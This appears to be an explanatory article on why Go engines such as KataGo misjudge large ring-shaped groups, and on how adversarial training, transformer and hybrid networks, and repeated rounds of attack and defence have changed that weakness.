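The proposal starts from the fact that information in a convolutional network moves only one step across the board per layer, which Wu likens to a game of telephone. Each layer also has its own weights, so the network has to learn separately at each layer how to pass the information on.

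A group's liberties may lie at opposite ends of the board, so the network needs a way to add them up. Wu suggests that it keeps running totals and passes them along the connected stones. For example, if a stone has one liberty and receives a total of three from its eastern neighbour, it would pass four to its western neighbour. Totals from the west would travel east in the same way.

### A toy model of the double count

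Take 12 stones in a row, each with one liberty of its own. Let ℓᵢ be the number of liberties next to stone i, and let Eᵢ(k) and Wᵢ(k) be the totals that have reached it from its two sides after k layers. Both totals start at 0, and each layer updates them:

Eᵢ(k + 1) = ℓᵢ₊₁ + Eᵢ₊₁(k)

Wᵢ(k + 1) = ℓᵢ₋₁ + Wᵢ₋₁(k)

The group's liberty count, as it stands at stone i, is

ℓᵢ + Eᵢ(k) + Wᵢ(k)

In an open chain of 12 stones, the count stops at 12 because there are no more stones past the ends to add to it. If the chain closes into a ring, stone 12 is also next to stone 1, so the count keeps growing. Every layer adds one liberty from each side, so after k layers the count is 2k + 1.

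| Layers | Count at an end stone of the chain | Count at the sixth stone of the chain | Count at any stone of the ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| 6 | 7 | 12 | 13 |
| 11 | 12 | 12 | 23 |
| 20 | 12 | 12 | 41 |

After six layers, the ring's count is already one too high, because it includes the liberty of the stone directly opposite twice, once from each side. After 20 layers, the count is 41 instead of 12. The rule also works for groups that branch, as long as the total each stone passes to a neighbour excludes what came from that neighbour.

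In the same model, the count remains too high as an opponent fills the ring's liberties. If three evenly spaced liberties remain, the count after 20 layers is 10 or 11, depending on the stone. The ring would appear to be well ahead in a capturing race against a group with six liberties, although it is three behind. With one liberty left, the count is 3 or 4, so the ring would look safe for now, even though the opponent could capture it on the next move.

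This example only illustrates the hypothesis. Nobody has found such a circuit in a Go network, and a real one would surely be less crude. But double counting always makes a ring look stronger than it is, which would explain why several engines are confidently wrong in favour of the ring's owner. Unfamiliarity with rings alone would not explain the direction of the error.

To count a ring correctly, the network would have to keep track of which stones it had already included. Wu compares the flaw to a common programming mistake, in which a program explores a set of connected points without recording the ones it has visited. Such a program still works on branching shapes but fails on loops. The correct version needs more memory, which in a neural network means more of its capacity.

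Training rarely rewards the network for using that capacity. Wu estimates that large rings which aren't already safe for some other reason occur in fewer than 0.1% of games. He says a notable case comes up in top professional play only every few years and is usually news among Go commentators. Small rings, such as the stones around a one-point eye, are extremely common, but the network can recognise them as a whole with only a few layers. Even for large rings, the faulty rule often gives the right answer by luck. Writing as lightvector in the forum thread, Wu points out that many such groups have enough liberties or eyes to live, partly because eyes that would be false elsewhere can be real in a ring.

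The hypothesis also suggests why separately trained engines would share the flaw. One commenter on LessWrong took KataGo's failure as evidence against the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that different learners tend to arrive at the same concepts. The commenter thought that liberties were a clear concept in a simple game, yet KataGo had learned something slightly different. Wu replied that two simple concepts fit the data almost equally well: the number of distinct empty points next to the group, and the sum from walking along its stones. So few games distinguish them that a small difference in how easy they are to learn can determine which one a network learns. If the sum is easier for all networks of a certain kind, they will all learn it.

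### The evidence for double counting

The best evidence comes from positions that Wu edited. In the first kind, a group surrounds some enemy stones and links back to itself, forming a loop. In two other kinds, Wu broke the loop with a crosscut, an arrangement of four stones in which each player's two stones are diagonal neighbours, but the surrounding stones still trap the group inside. KataGo consistently had trouble with the first kind and none with the other two. This was true whether most of the surrounding group's liberties were outside or shared with the group inside.

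A commenter in the thread doubted that loops could fully explain the flaw, because KataGo solves simpler problems in which a group has liberties on the inside. Wu replied that his account predicts this success, since those problems contain no large loop.

The edited positions show that the loop matters, but they don't show how the network uses it. A network that had learned to treat any large enclosing ring as alive would fail in the same positions. The double-counting account predicts more specifically that the exaggeration shrinks as the ring gets longer, because in the toy model the count after k layers is the same for every ring with one liberty per stone. A ring with more than 2k stones has no exaggeration. The main KataGo network in the attack has 40 blocks, usually with two convolutions each, so totals could travel about 80 steps and go around a 12-stone ring more than six times. Testing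 rings of different lengths on shallow and deep networks could show whether the error changes in this way.

This explanation fits KataGo less well than Leela Zero, because parts of KataGo's network gather information from the whole board within one layer, so information doesn't have to travel step by step. But a summary of the whole board may not show which stones belong to which group. KataGo also receives liberty counts as input, which should prevent some miscounting of liberties. Wu, however, expects strong networks to mostly track the number of moves an opponent would realistically need to capture a group, rather than its exact liberties. A group with two liberties can take three moves to capture if the opponent must first connect some stones safely. The network would have to compute that number, and could still double count it.

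Wu said he was more than 70% confident in the fairly general claim that convolutional networks and a shortage of examples are together the main reason for the flaw, even if the details are wrong. But he proposed the particular counting rule "without explicit evidence or confirmation". He also noted that within two months of KataGo's training run starting a few tenths of a percent of its games from ring positions, the network's predictions for many such positions had shifted dramatically. This supports the part about scarce examples, but it is little evidence for the counting rule, since more examples would help under almost any explanation.

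Researchers could look for the running totals inside a network. Haoxing Du, who had studied the internals of Leela Zero's policy network, wrote in the same thread that one group had looked into a problem related to liberty counting but "didn't get very far". She had not examined the ring attack, but thought it would probably not be hard to get a rough idea of why it works.

### Eyes instead of liberties

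The network may be double-counting eyes rather than liberties. In his forum post, lightvector describes a rule that follows a group in every direction and counts "eyes and/or liberties" until the group ends. Under this rule, the group counts as strong if the total comes to two eyes, or to more liberties than the neighbouring groups have.

Double counting is more harmful with eyes, because a group needs two to be unconditionally alive. Suppose the ring of 12 stones has a single real eye, next to one of the stones. After six layers, the stone directly opposite has received that eye from both sides, so its count is two. After 12 layers, every stone has a count of at least two. The network would then classify a group that can be captured as unconditionally alive.

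Wu has recommended that researchers look at eyes first. A network learns from its training data to assign near certainty to the survival of any group with more than one eye. Having many liberties doesn't guarantee survival, since every enemy group nearby may have two eyes while the group has none. Networks might therefore judge a group with an impossibly high liberty count differently, but they should all treat a group with an extra eye as alive. This fits KataGo's win estimates above 99% and the agreement between engines.

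The rings in actual games are hard to reconcile with the simplest version of this account. Tseng and colleagues describe a later adversary that induces its victim to form a ring with an eye, and they contrast this with the original attack. If the original rings usually had no complete eye, the network must have been adding up partial or false eyes, or miscounting liberties instead. It could also miscount both, because the same relay could carry both totals. Comparing positions edited so that the rings differ only in their eyes, or only in their liberties, would help separate the two explanations.

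### Does the fault lie in convolution?

If the flaw comes from passing information between neighbouring points, a vision transformer might avoid it, because self-attention connects every part of the board within one layer. In 2023, Wu could see why a convolutional network would be susceptible, but thought a transformer "could go either way".

Tseng and colleagues kept KataGo's inputs, output layers and general training method, but replaced the convolutional layers in between with a transformer that divides the board into squares of two by two points. They trained it from scratch on its own self-play games, moving from a 4-layer network to 8-layer and then 16-layer networks. The training took 563 days of computing on one V100 chip, compared with about 21,700 for the KataGo network in the original attack.

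The resulting engine was strong, though weaker than KataGo at the same number of visits. Tseng and colleagues estimate its rating at 3,863 with 32,768 visits and 3,974 with 65,536 visits. The highest rating a human had ever reached was 3,877. The engine reached ninth place on the KGS server and played three games against professionals. According to *Vision transformer*, it beat Yilun Yang, a 7-dan professional, by 12 points. It lost to Ryan Li, a 4-dan, then won a rematch by four points after Li agreed to avoid the Flying Dagger.

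This engine still had the ring flaw. The original adversary won 2.5% of its games against the engine at 512 visits, and after further training against it, won 78% at 65,536 visits. That training took 409 days on the same chip, less than the engine's own training. Pelrine also beat the engine at 65,536 visits. He set up the inside group by move 56 and began filling the ring's liberties around move 176. After move 208, the engine could no longer save its stones.

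To check whether the attack trained against the transformer was specific to transformers, Tseng and colleagues tested the same adversary on a small convolutional network trained in the same way. That network was also highly vulnerable, so the attack was not specific to transformers. The convolutional network became vulnerable to the original adversary at a lower playing strength, which may mean that transformers are slightly more robust. In both engines, the vulnerability appeared early in training and tended to grow as they became stronger. Their judgment of rings did not necessarily get worse, because a weaker engine, like the early KataGo checkpoint, may save its rings by accident.

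Sixteen layers may be too few for a transformer to work out which stones are connected and whether they form a loop. Attention links distant stones directly, but that doesn't establish that they belong to the same group. However, the adversary still beat the engine on a 13-by-13 board, and Tseng and colleagues constructed a ring position on an 11-by-11 board that it misjudged at 512 visits. Rings are shorter on small boards, so the engine should have done much better there if depth were the problem. The researchers doubt that a slightly deeper transformer would help, though they don't rule out a much deeper one or some other architecture.

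They conclude that convolution does not cause the flaw, but the experiment shows only that an engine can have the flaw without convolution. The transformer might make the same mistake through a different mechanism, and convolution might still make the flaw more likely or more severe. Still, the experiment is strong evidence against the version of Wu's hypothesis in which step-by-step relays between neighbouring points are essential.

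### A network that combines both designs

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju et al., 2025) reports a more encouraging result from ResTNet, a hybrid network that alternates convolutional blocks, which handle local detail, with transformer blocks, which handle the whole board. The version for full-size Go has seven convolutional and three transformer blocks, and its transformer blocks treat every point separately instead of grouping points into squares. The paper compares it with a network of ten convolutional blocks. Both networks learned from a million games between strong human players on the Go server Tygem.

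They used 24 games in which the adversary had captured a ring from KataGo. In the first test, each network had to predict who would own the ring's stones at the end of the game, with 1 for Black and −1 for White. The researchers scored the predictions by their mean squared error:

error = average of (prediction − actual owner)²

A confident correct prediction gives an error near 0, and a confident wrong one gives an error near 4, because the two values are 2 apart. A network that always predicted 0, or "undecided", would have an error of exactly 1. The convolutional network's error averaged 2.58. In 20 of the 24 games its error was above 1, and in half of them it was above 3, so it was confidently wrong about most of the stones. The hybrid's error averaged 1.07, and in 11 games it was above 1. The hybrid had lost most of the false confidence, but on average it did no better than always predicting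 0.

In the second test, each network played the adversary 30 times from each of 24 positions taken from those games, with the ring already on the board. The attack succeeded in 70.44% of games against the convolutional network and 23.91% against the hybrid.

The hybrid did better from all 24 positions, so the difference between these two networks is very unlikely to be luck. But Ju and colleagues report results for only one network of each kind, and another training run might have given a larger or smaller gap. The hybrid is also stronger overall. It won 60.9% of its games against four small KataGo networks, while the convolutional network won 53.6%, so some of the hybrid's successful defences may reflect ordinary skill.

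A network's accuracy in the first test doesn't fully predict its resistance to attack in the second. If both tests number the games in the same order, the convolutional network judged the ring in game 24 almost perfectly, with an error of 0.001, yet the attack succeeded in 28 of 30 attempts from the corresponding position. The network may recognise a captured ring at the end of a game without detecting the threat early enough to prevent the capture.

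The larger limitation is that the adversary had learned to beat KataGo, and Ju and colleagues report no attempt to retrain it against the hybrid. In Tseng and colleagues' experiment, such retraining turned an adversary that nearly always lost into one that usually won. The rings were also already in place, so the 23.91% doesn't measure how often an adversary could lead the hybrid into a ring from an empty board. The test does show that changing the architecture, with the same training games, can make a network judge a given set of rings better.

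The hybrid also did better on ladders, which depend on distant stones too. Ju and colleagues trained a small additional output to predict from each network's internal values whether the defender would escape. Its accuracy was 59.15% with the other network and 80.01% with the hybrid. The gain on rings may therefore come from better use of distant information in general.

How a network combines the two designs also matters. On a nine-by-nine board, a six-block network made only of transformer blocks won 39.85% of its games against KataGo networks, compared with 54.6% for one made only of convolutional blocks and 60.8% for the best mixture. A pure transformer of modest size seems to handle local detail poorly, so the engine of Tseng and colleagues may not have been the best test of what whole-board information can do.

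KataGo released transformer networks in 2026, and the Go analysis service AI Sensei adopted them. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* reports significantly stronger analysis at nearly the same speed and fewer misreads in complicated fights, but gives no results for rings. Even a good result on rings would be hard to credit to the new design, because KataGo had been training on ring positions since December 2022. To isolate the design's effect, researchers would need to compare a transformer with a convolutional network trained on the same games, and retrain an adversary against each.

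### Does the fault lie in self-play?

Convolution appears to be ruled out, so Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining cause. They suggest that an engine that plays only against itself may explore less and learn a way of judging groups that fails on rings.

The training method could produce this error because the value output learns from the results of games. Suppose both sides treat a ring as safe when the opponent could capture it. The opponent then has no reason to fill the ring's liberties, so the ring survives and its owner often wins. The result appears to confirm that the ring was safe. The network can learn otherwise only from games in which one side attacks the ring anyway.

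Such games could be very rare. KataGo had played about 57 million games by the time of the attack. At Wu's upper limit of 0.1%, about 57,000 of them would have contained a large, insecure ring. If the opponent captured the ring in 1% of these, a hypothetical rate, only 570 games would have exposed the network's mistake.

Winning half its games against a copy of itself also says nothing about how an engine fares against an opponent that looks for its weaknesses. Game theorists measure this with exploitability, the amount by which a strategy's worst result falls short of what it would get in a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone. Tseng and colleagues take the term from *Approximate exploitability*, a 2022 paper by Timbers and colleagues. In Go, if each player takes Black half the time, the equilibrium win rate is 50% by symmetry, so

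exploitability = 0.5 − (win rate against the most damaging opponent)

Testing an engine against one adversary gives only a lower bound on its exploitability, because another opponent might beat the engine more often. KataGo won 2.7% of its games against the cyclic adversary at 4,096 visits, so its exploitability was at least 0.473 out of a maximum of 0.5. The transformer engine's exploitability was at least 0.28 at 65,536 visits.

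Other training methods try to reduce exploitability directly. Some train against a population of different strategies. Others try to approximate an equilibrium, and these have produced strong programs for poker and Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces. Tseng and colleagues think such methods might discover the cyclic attack and train the network to resist it, but they leave this to future work.

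The hybrid experiment offers some evidence against self-play as a necessary cause, because neither of its networks learned from self-play.

| Network | Design | Training games | Result with rings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo | Convolutional | Self-play | Both misjudge them |
| Engine of Tseng and colleagues | Transformer | Self-play | Loses 78% of games to a retrained adversary |
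| Comparison network of Tseng and colleagues | Convolutional | Self-play | Highly vulnerable to the same adversary |
| Comparison network of Ju and colleagues | Convolutional | Human games | Attack succeeds in 70.44% of games that start with a ring |
| Hybrid of Ju and colleagues | Both | Human games | Attack succeeds in 23.91% of games that start with a ring |

Ju and colleagues trained their convolutional network only on games by humans, who can see that a ring is in danger, yet it misjudged most of the rings with high confidence. A shortage of examples can explain this, since large insecure rings are rare in human games too, but blind spots shared by two copies of an engine can't. Ju and colleagues expect, but haven't tested, that training their hybrid by self-play would make it more robust. Tseng and colleagues' suspicion would imply the opposite.

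Self-play and a network's design may both still make the shortage worse. One commenter in the LessWrong thread argued that the two causes could work together. If a network can't recognise rings in general, training against an attacker who builds them in the top left corner may teach it to be careful only in that corner. The attacker then moves to another corner, and by the time the network has adapted, it may no longer be careful in the first.

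Early results from KataGo's training suggest that self-play can correct at least part of the misjudgement if rings come up often enough. Games between copies of KataGo that began from ring positions improved its predictions, even though no adversary demonstrated the attack.

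## What does adversarial training change, in classifiers and in Go engines?

The LessWrong comment limited its claim to "non-adversarially trained" networks. Adversarial training might leave a network with few failures, or with failures that other networks don't share. The claim hasn't covered KataGo since December 2022, when David Wu added ring positions to its training. Researchers have attacked it several times since then, so there is evidence from Go as well as from images.

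### Training against the worst change

Standard training looks for the weights θ that give the lowest average loss on the training pictures. Adversarial training looks for the weights that give the lowest average loss after the most damaging change the budget allows:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here E is the average over the training pictures, δ is the change to a picture x, and y is its correct class. The inner maximum is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the results. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so researchers approximate it with an attack such as PGD. With ten attack steps per picture, training needs about eleven times as many gradient computations as ordinary training. The one-step method of Goodfellow and colleagues is the approximation that requires the least computation.

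The MIT team's definition of a non-robust feature shows which patterns this objective discourages. In the linear example, a feature that varies by σ between pictures and has a correlation of ρ with the label keeps a value of ρ − ε/σ under attack. It stays useful only if

σ > ε/ρ

If ρ is 0.5, a budget of 0.1 rules out features with σ below 0.2, while a budget of 3 rules out those with σ below 6. So a small budget discourages only the most fragile patterns, and a large one many more.

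Adversarial training can protect a classifier considerably, as the MIT team's CIFAR-10 results showed. An attack built on another model can't do more damage than the best direct attack with the same budget, so a network that resists the best direct attack also resists transferred ones. But PGD may miss the best attack, and an attacker may use a larger budget than the one used in training.

### Why slightly robust networks make better sources

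An attacker can also use adversarial training to improve the source model. In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) built targeted attacks on ResNet-50s given different amounts of adversarial training on ImageNet. They altered 1,000 photographs, one from each class, and used each class once as a target. The attack took 300 steps and could change each pixel value by up to 16/255. At each step it randomly transformed the picture before computing the gradient, blurred the gradient, and kept some momentum from earlier steps.

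The table gives the share of altered photographs that each receiving network assigned to the target class.

| Receiving network | Source with standard training | Source trained with ε = 0.1 | Source trained with ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% |
| VGG-16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| MobileNet v2 | 22.9% | 52.5% | 47.2% |
| ResNet-50 v2 | 15.3% | 64.5% | 59.5% |
| ViT (a vision transformer) | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
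| CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

CLIP is a transformer-based model trained to match pictures with written descriptions, without using ImageNet's labels. A slightly robust convolutional network can therefore produce attacks that work on a model with a different architecture and training objective.

The budgets in the column headings are Euclidean distances. A budget of 0.1, spread evenly over the 150,000 values of a photograph, changes each value by less than a tenth of a brightness level. Training a network against such small changes hardly protects it from an attack that can change each value by up to 16 levels. Yet this training nearly doubled the attack's success against VGG-16 and multiplied its success against the vision transformer by more than eight.

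Attacks on convolutional networks worked best with a source budget of about 0.1 and became less effective at higher budgets. Springer and colleagues suggest that a highly robust source does not use many of the fragile patterns that standard networks rely on, so an attack built on it does not alter them. Judging by the formula for σ, a little robustness plausibly helps because it would remove the source's most fragile patterns, which may be the ones most peculiar to that network. The attack would then have to alter patterns that more networks use.

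They also built attacks that targeted the source network's representation instead of its final answer. Attacks built on slightly robust networks changed other networks' representations in corresponding ways, but attacks built on standard networks had much less of this effect. They conclude that a slightly robust network's features overlap with those of every standard network they tested, while no standard network's features overlapped as broadly with those of the others.

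This makes a low transfer rate harder to interpret. The slightly robust source reveals a weakness in the vision transformer that the standard ResNet-50 does not. Someone who tried only the standard source, with which the transformer gave the target answer for 3.9% of pictures, might conclude that convolutional networks and transformers have little in common. But the two sources are different networks, so the success of the slightly robust one doesn't prove that the standard ResNet-50 shares that weakness with the transformer. All the sources were also ResNet-50s, and other designs might gain less from the same training.

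### Robust classifiers can fool one another

Springer and colleagues also attacked networks adversarially trained with a Euclidean budget of 3. The attack could change each of an image's 150,000 values by up to 16/255, which gives a maximum Euclidean distance of about 24, or eight times the training budget. Adversarial examples built on standard networks still did not transfer to these networks, but the success rate rose substantially as the source network became more robust.

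Adversarial training thus removed the failures that attacks on standard networks exploit, but adversarially trained networks were still vulnerable to attacks built on other adversarially trained networks. One explanation is that it makes networks more alike. If adversarial training rules out the most fragile patterns, each network has fewer patterns to use, and two networks are more likely to use the same ones.

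Some of this transfer has a less worrying explanation. An attack has to alter prominent patterns to fool a robust network, and if large changes are allowed, it may start to add visible features of the target class. A person might then see some resemblance to the target too, which would make the receiving network's answer less clearly a mistake. Either way, adversarial training does not guarantee that the remaining failures are unique to one network.

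### KataGo after training on ring positions

In Go, the worst case is an opponent's whole strategy. The corresponding objective is

min over θ of max over opponents of (opponent's win rate against the engine with weights θ)

An engine that reached this minimum would have an exploitability of zero. But the inner maximum is much harder to approximate for Go engines than for image classifiers. PGD can attack a picture in a few steps, while training the original ring adversary took years of computing on one chip. An image attack also searches the small changes to a picture, and there is no comparable set of small changes to a strategy.

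Wu used a method that needed less computation, which Tseng and colleagues call positional adversarial training. He started 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from hand-written positions based on the adversary's attack, and KataGo played both sides from there. As players found other ring positions online, he added them, and the share rose to a few tenths of a percent.

KataGo's adversarial training worked against the original adversary. *Early adversarial training*, a page by the attack team, reports that KataGo's May 2023 network, playing without search, won 1,882 of 2,000 games against that adversary. The team then trained the adversary further against the new network, and the adversary began to win again. The next two networks were vulnerable in the same way.

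| KataGo network | Retrained adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits | Win rate with more search | Adversary's training compute as a share of KataGo's |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 visits | 13% |
| December 2023 | 65% | 27% at 65,536 visits | 13% |
| May 2024 | 75% | 56% at 65,536 visits | 9% |

These shares include the training each adversary inherited from earlier versions. The last adversary needed only 293 further days on a V100. The 17.5% is less certain than the other figures because it comes from seven wins in only 40 games.

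Each row has a different adversary, so the rising win rates don't show that KataGo became more vulnerable. The adversary trained against the May 2024 network also won 35% of its games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, more than the adversary trained against the December network won. Tseng and colleagues guess that the earlier adversary happened to learn a narrow form of the attack that was hard to improve.

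KataGo adapts well to attacks it has seen. In February 2024, Wu added positions from the team's latest adversaries to the training. By May, the adversary that had won 65% of its games at 4,096 visits was winning 3%. The next successful adversary steered KataGo into a larger, oblong ring. A person would see this as the same trick, and capturing the group inside the ring before the opponent captures the ring still works as a defence. KataGo evidently hadn't learned that defence in a general form.

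The training seems to have narrowed the range of attacks that work. Unlike the original adversary, the one made for the December 2023 network built nearly the same shape inside the ring every time. Its attack was also hard for a person to copy, and Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to beat that network with it at 512 visits. According to *Positional adversarial training*, another of the team's pages, he succeeded by disguising the final threat. The move that took one of the ring's last liberties also threatened to cut off some stones attached to the ring, so it looked like a natural move made for another purpose.

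The large oblong ring was easier. Pelrine used it to beat the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits on his third attempt. After a year of training on ring positions, the engine could still lose to a strong amateur who had studied the attack.

### The gift attack

One adversary found a weakness unrelated to cyclic groups. It won 91% of its games against the December 2023 network when the network used 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues estimate that the network already plays better than any human at 64 visits.

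The attack depends on positional superko, a rule that forbids any move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board. It works as follows:

1. KataGo has a single stone next to one of the adversary's dead groups. For no good reason, it adds a second stone beside the first, and the adversary can now capture both.
2. The adversary captures the two stones by playing one of its own.
3. KataGo would like to capture that stone in return, but this would restore the board as it was before the gift, so the rule forbids it.
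4. KataGo has to play somewhere else, and the adversary uses its next move to give the dead group a second eye. The group is now alive.

In one game on the team's page, KataGo's estimated chance of winning reached 98% by move 24. It first offered two stones at move 206, when doing so was still harmless, and repeated the offer several times. After the adversary made an eye at the top of the board, KataGo offered stones again at move 344, which brought the adversary's whole group back to life. KataGo made the same mistake on the left side at move 366 and lost by 10.5 points.

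KataGo had trained with superko, and its network receives an input that marks the moves superko forbids, so unfamiliarity with the rule does not explain these moves. Even without superko, the gift would not have helped KataGo.

Wu's best guess is that the network overgeneralises from ordinary games. Similar shapes occur fairly often in those games, but the order of moves usually makes them harmless, and the choice of superko rule affects almost no positions. When he changed the rule in positions from the attack, the network's predictions stayed the same, so it had apparently not learned that the rule could matter there.

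He also points out that the blind spot is only two or three moves deep, so search can correct it much more easily than a misjudged ring. Consistent with this, the attack's win rate drops sharply when KataGo uses more than about 1,000 visits. Pelrine could carry out the attack against KataGo at a single visit, but several attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed because KataGo didn't offer the stones. He and his colleagues suspect that the gift has to look good enough for KataGo to play it, but not so interesting that the search examines the moves that follow.

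The gift attack transferred even less than the original ring attack. The adversary won no games against KataGo's June 2022 network or the team's vision-transformer engine, even when these engines used only four visits. But Wu found that older KataGo networks also misjudged positions from the attack. The networks shared the weakness, but the adversary had learned to produce such positions against only one of them. Training on examples of the attack also worked here, and the same adversary won none of 200 games against the May 2024 network.

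### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu's method depends on people to supply the positions. Tseng and colleagues tried to automate the process with iterated adversarial training, in which an engine learns to beat an adversary, the adversary learns to beat the improved engine, and so on. They completed nine rounds, starting with the June 2022 KataGo network and the original ring adversary.

In each round, the engine played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. The self-play was meant to preserve its general strength, but at 4,096 visits, the final engine still lost 66% of its games to the network it had started from. It remained much stronger than any human.

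With 256 visits, the engine was soon beating each new adversary more than 95% of the time, and it kept its defences against all the earlier ones. But it rarely reached 100%, even though the adversaries were very weak players by ordinary standards, and it remained vulnerable when it had only a few visits.

Finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them. Over nine rounds, the attacks took 5,114 days on a V100 and the defences took 282. In the fourth round, the adversary needed 1,195 days and the engine eight, although Tseng and colleagues think a better choice of opponents would have saved the adversary 420 days. A more efficient attack would therefore allow many more rounds, and they suggest that training against enough different attacks might eventually produce a secure engine.

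The final engine was not trained against the ninth adversary, so the researchers used that adversary to test it. They also trained two other adversaries against the final engine without using any of the intermediate versions.

| Adversary | Starting point | Win rate at 512 visits | Win rate at 4,096 visits | Win rate at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth in the series | Eighth in the series | Not stated | 59% | 42% |
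| "Atari" | Early checkpoint that did not use rings | 81% | 4% | Not stated |
| "Stalling" | Original ring adversary | 91% | 5% | Not stated |

Tseng and colleagues also report a 90% win rate for the ninth adversary but don't say how many visits the engine used. The adversary's training, including everything it inherited, took 26% as much computing as the engine's. The ninth round alone took about 1,005 days of computing, less than 4% of the engine's total.

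All three adversaries attack rings. This is most informative for the "atari" adversary, which started from a checkpoint that had not yet learned to do so. A group is in atari when it has one liberty left, and this adversary leaves many of its own stones in atari. It leads the engine to build a ring held together by bamboo joints, pairs of stones that face each other across a gap of one point. These joints are normally strong, because if the opponent plays in the gap, the owner can connect through the other half. The adversary finally threatens to split a joint, and the engine connects it, which fills the ring's own last spare liberty. In a game shown in *Iterated adversarial training*, the engine lost on the next move. It could have saved itself by capturing one of the many stones in atari instead of connecting the joint.

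The nine adversaries in the series differed in similar ways. Some built a large group inside the ring and others a small one. Some added ko fights, and the last one used a diamond of four stones. Tseng and colleagues say these differences hardly affect how hard the attack is for a person to stop, but the engine had to learn each variation separately. Similarly, training AlexNet on unusual views of 30 objects did little to help it recognize other objects of the same classes in strange poses.

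Even so, the defended engine was harder to beat when it searched deeply. The "atari" adversary won over 60% of its games at 256 visits after 500 days of training, but its progress had stalled by about 1,400 days, when it won 4% at 4,096 visits. But a stalled adversary is weak evidence of safety, because the original one made little progress for a few hundred days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search. Three adversaries in the iterated series also did badly against the engines of their own rounds, yet the ninth adversary beat those engines easily.

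The ninth adversary won 66% of its games against KataGo's own December 2023 network at 256 visits and 36% at 4,096, although it had never trained against that network. The two defended engines had received different kinds of adversarial training, and their networks differed in depth and width. They were not fully independent, because both came from KataGo's main training run, but the result shows that engines can still share flaws after adversarial training.

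Transfer in the other direction was poor. The ring adversary made for the December 2023 network won 5% of its games against the engine with nine rounds of training. As with the digit classifiers of Szegedy and colleagues, testing only one direction could have missed most of the transfer.

### How well does KataGo judge rings now?

In a later interview with Go Magic, Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of ring positions it used to get wrong, but that the underlying problem is still unsolved. Go Magic's article list, *Did you know?*, dates the interview 23 March 2026. The interview is an edited version of a conversation on the podcast *All Things Go*, and that conversation may have taken place much earlier. My Podcast Data dates the podcast's first episode to 21 May 2024.

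Wu attributes the difficulty to the number of possible variations. Even an ordinary capturing race depends on how many liberties each group has, which ones they share, how large their eyes are, and whether there is a ko. Some liberties also take extra moves to fill, and three or four groups may be involved. A ring can combine with any of these. Even eight such features with three possible values each would give 3⁸ = 6,561 kinds of position. Training can cover the common ones and still miss a combination that an adversary will find.

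The training has to correct mistakes about rings in both directions, so making KataGo more pessimistic about them would also not be enough. Wu gives the example of a rule of thumb that an eye is usually false if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonally next to it. In a ring, such an eye can be real, so a network that relies on the rule may think a living ring is dead, which is the opposite of the mistake the adversary exploits.

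According to Wu, a person can often understand rings after a few examples, while the network seems to need examples of nearly every combination. This is consistent with the attacks, in which KataGo soon learned to stop each known adversary but lost to a new variation.

The figures from Tseng and colleagues don't show how much KataGo has improved since their tests. The latest network they attacked is from May 2024, and they did not test the larger networks that KataGo began to release that month. Wu's estimate also concerns positions that people already knew about. An engine could judge nearly all of those correctly and still lose most of its games to an adversary that looks for the exceptions.
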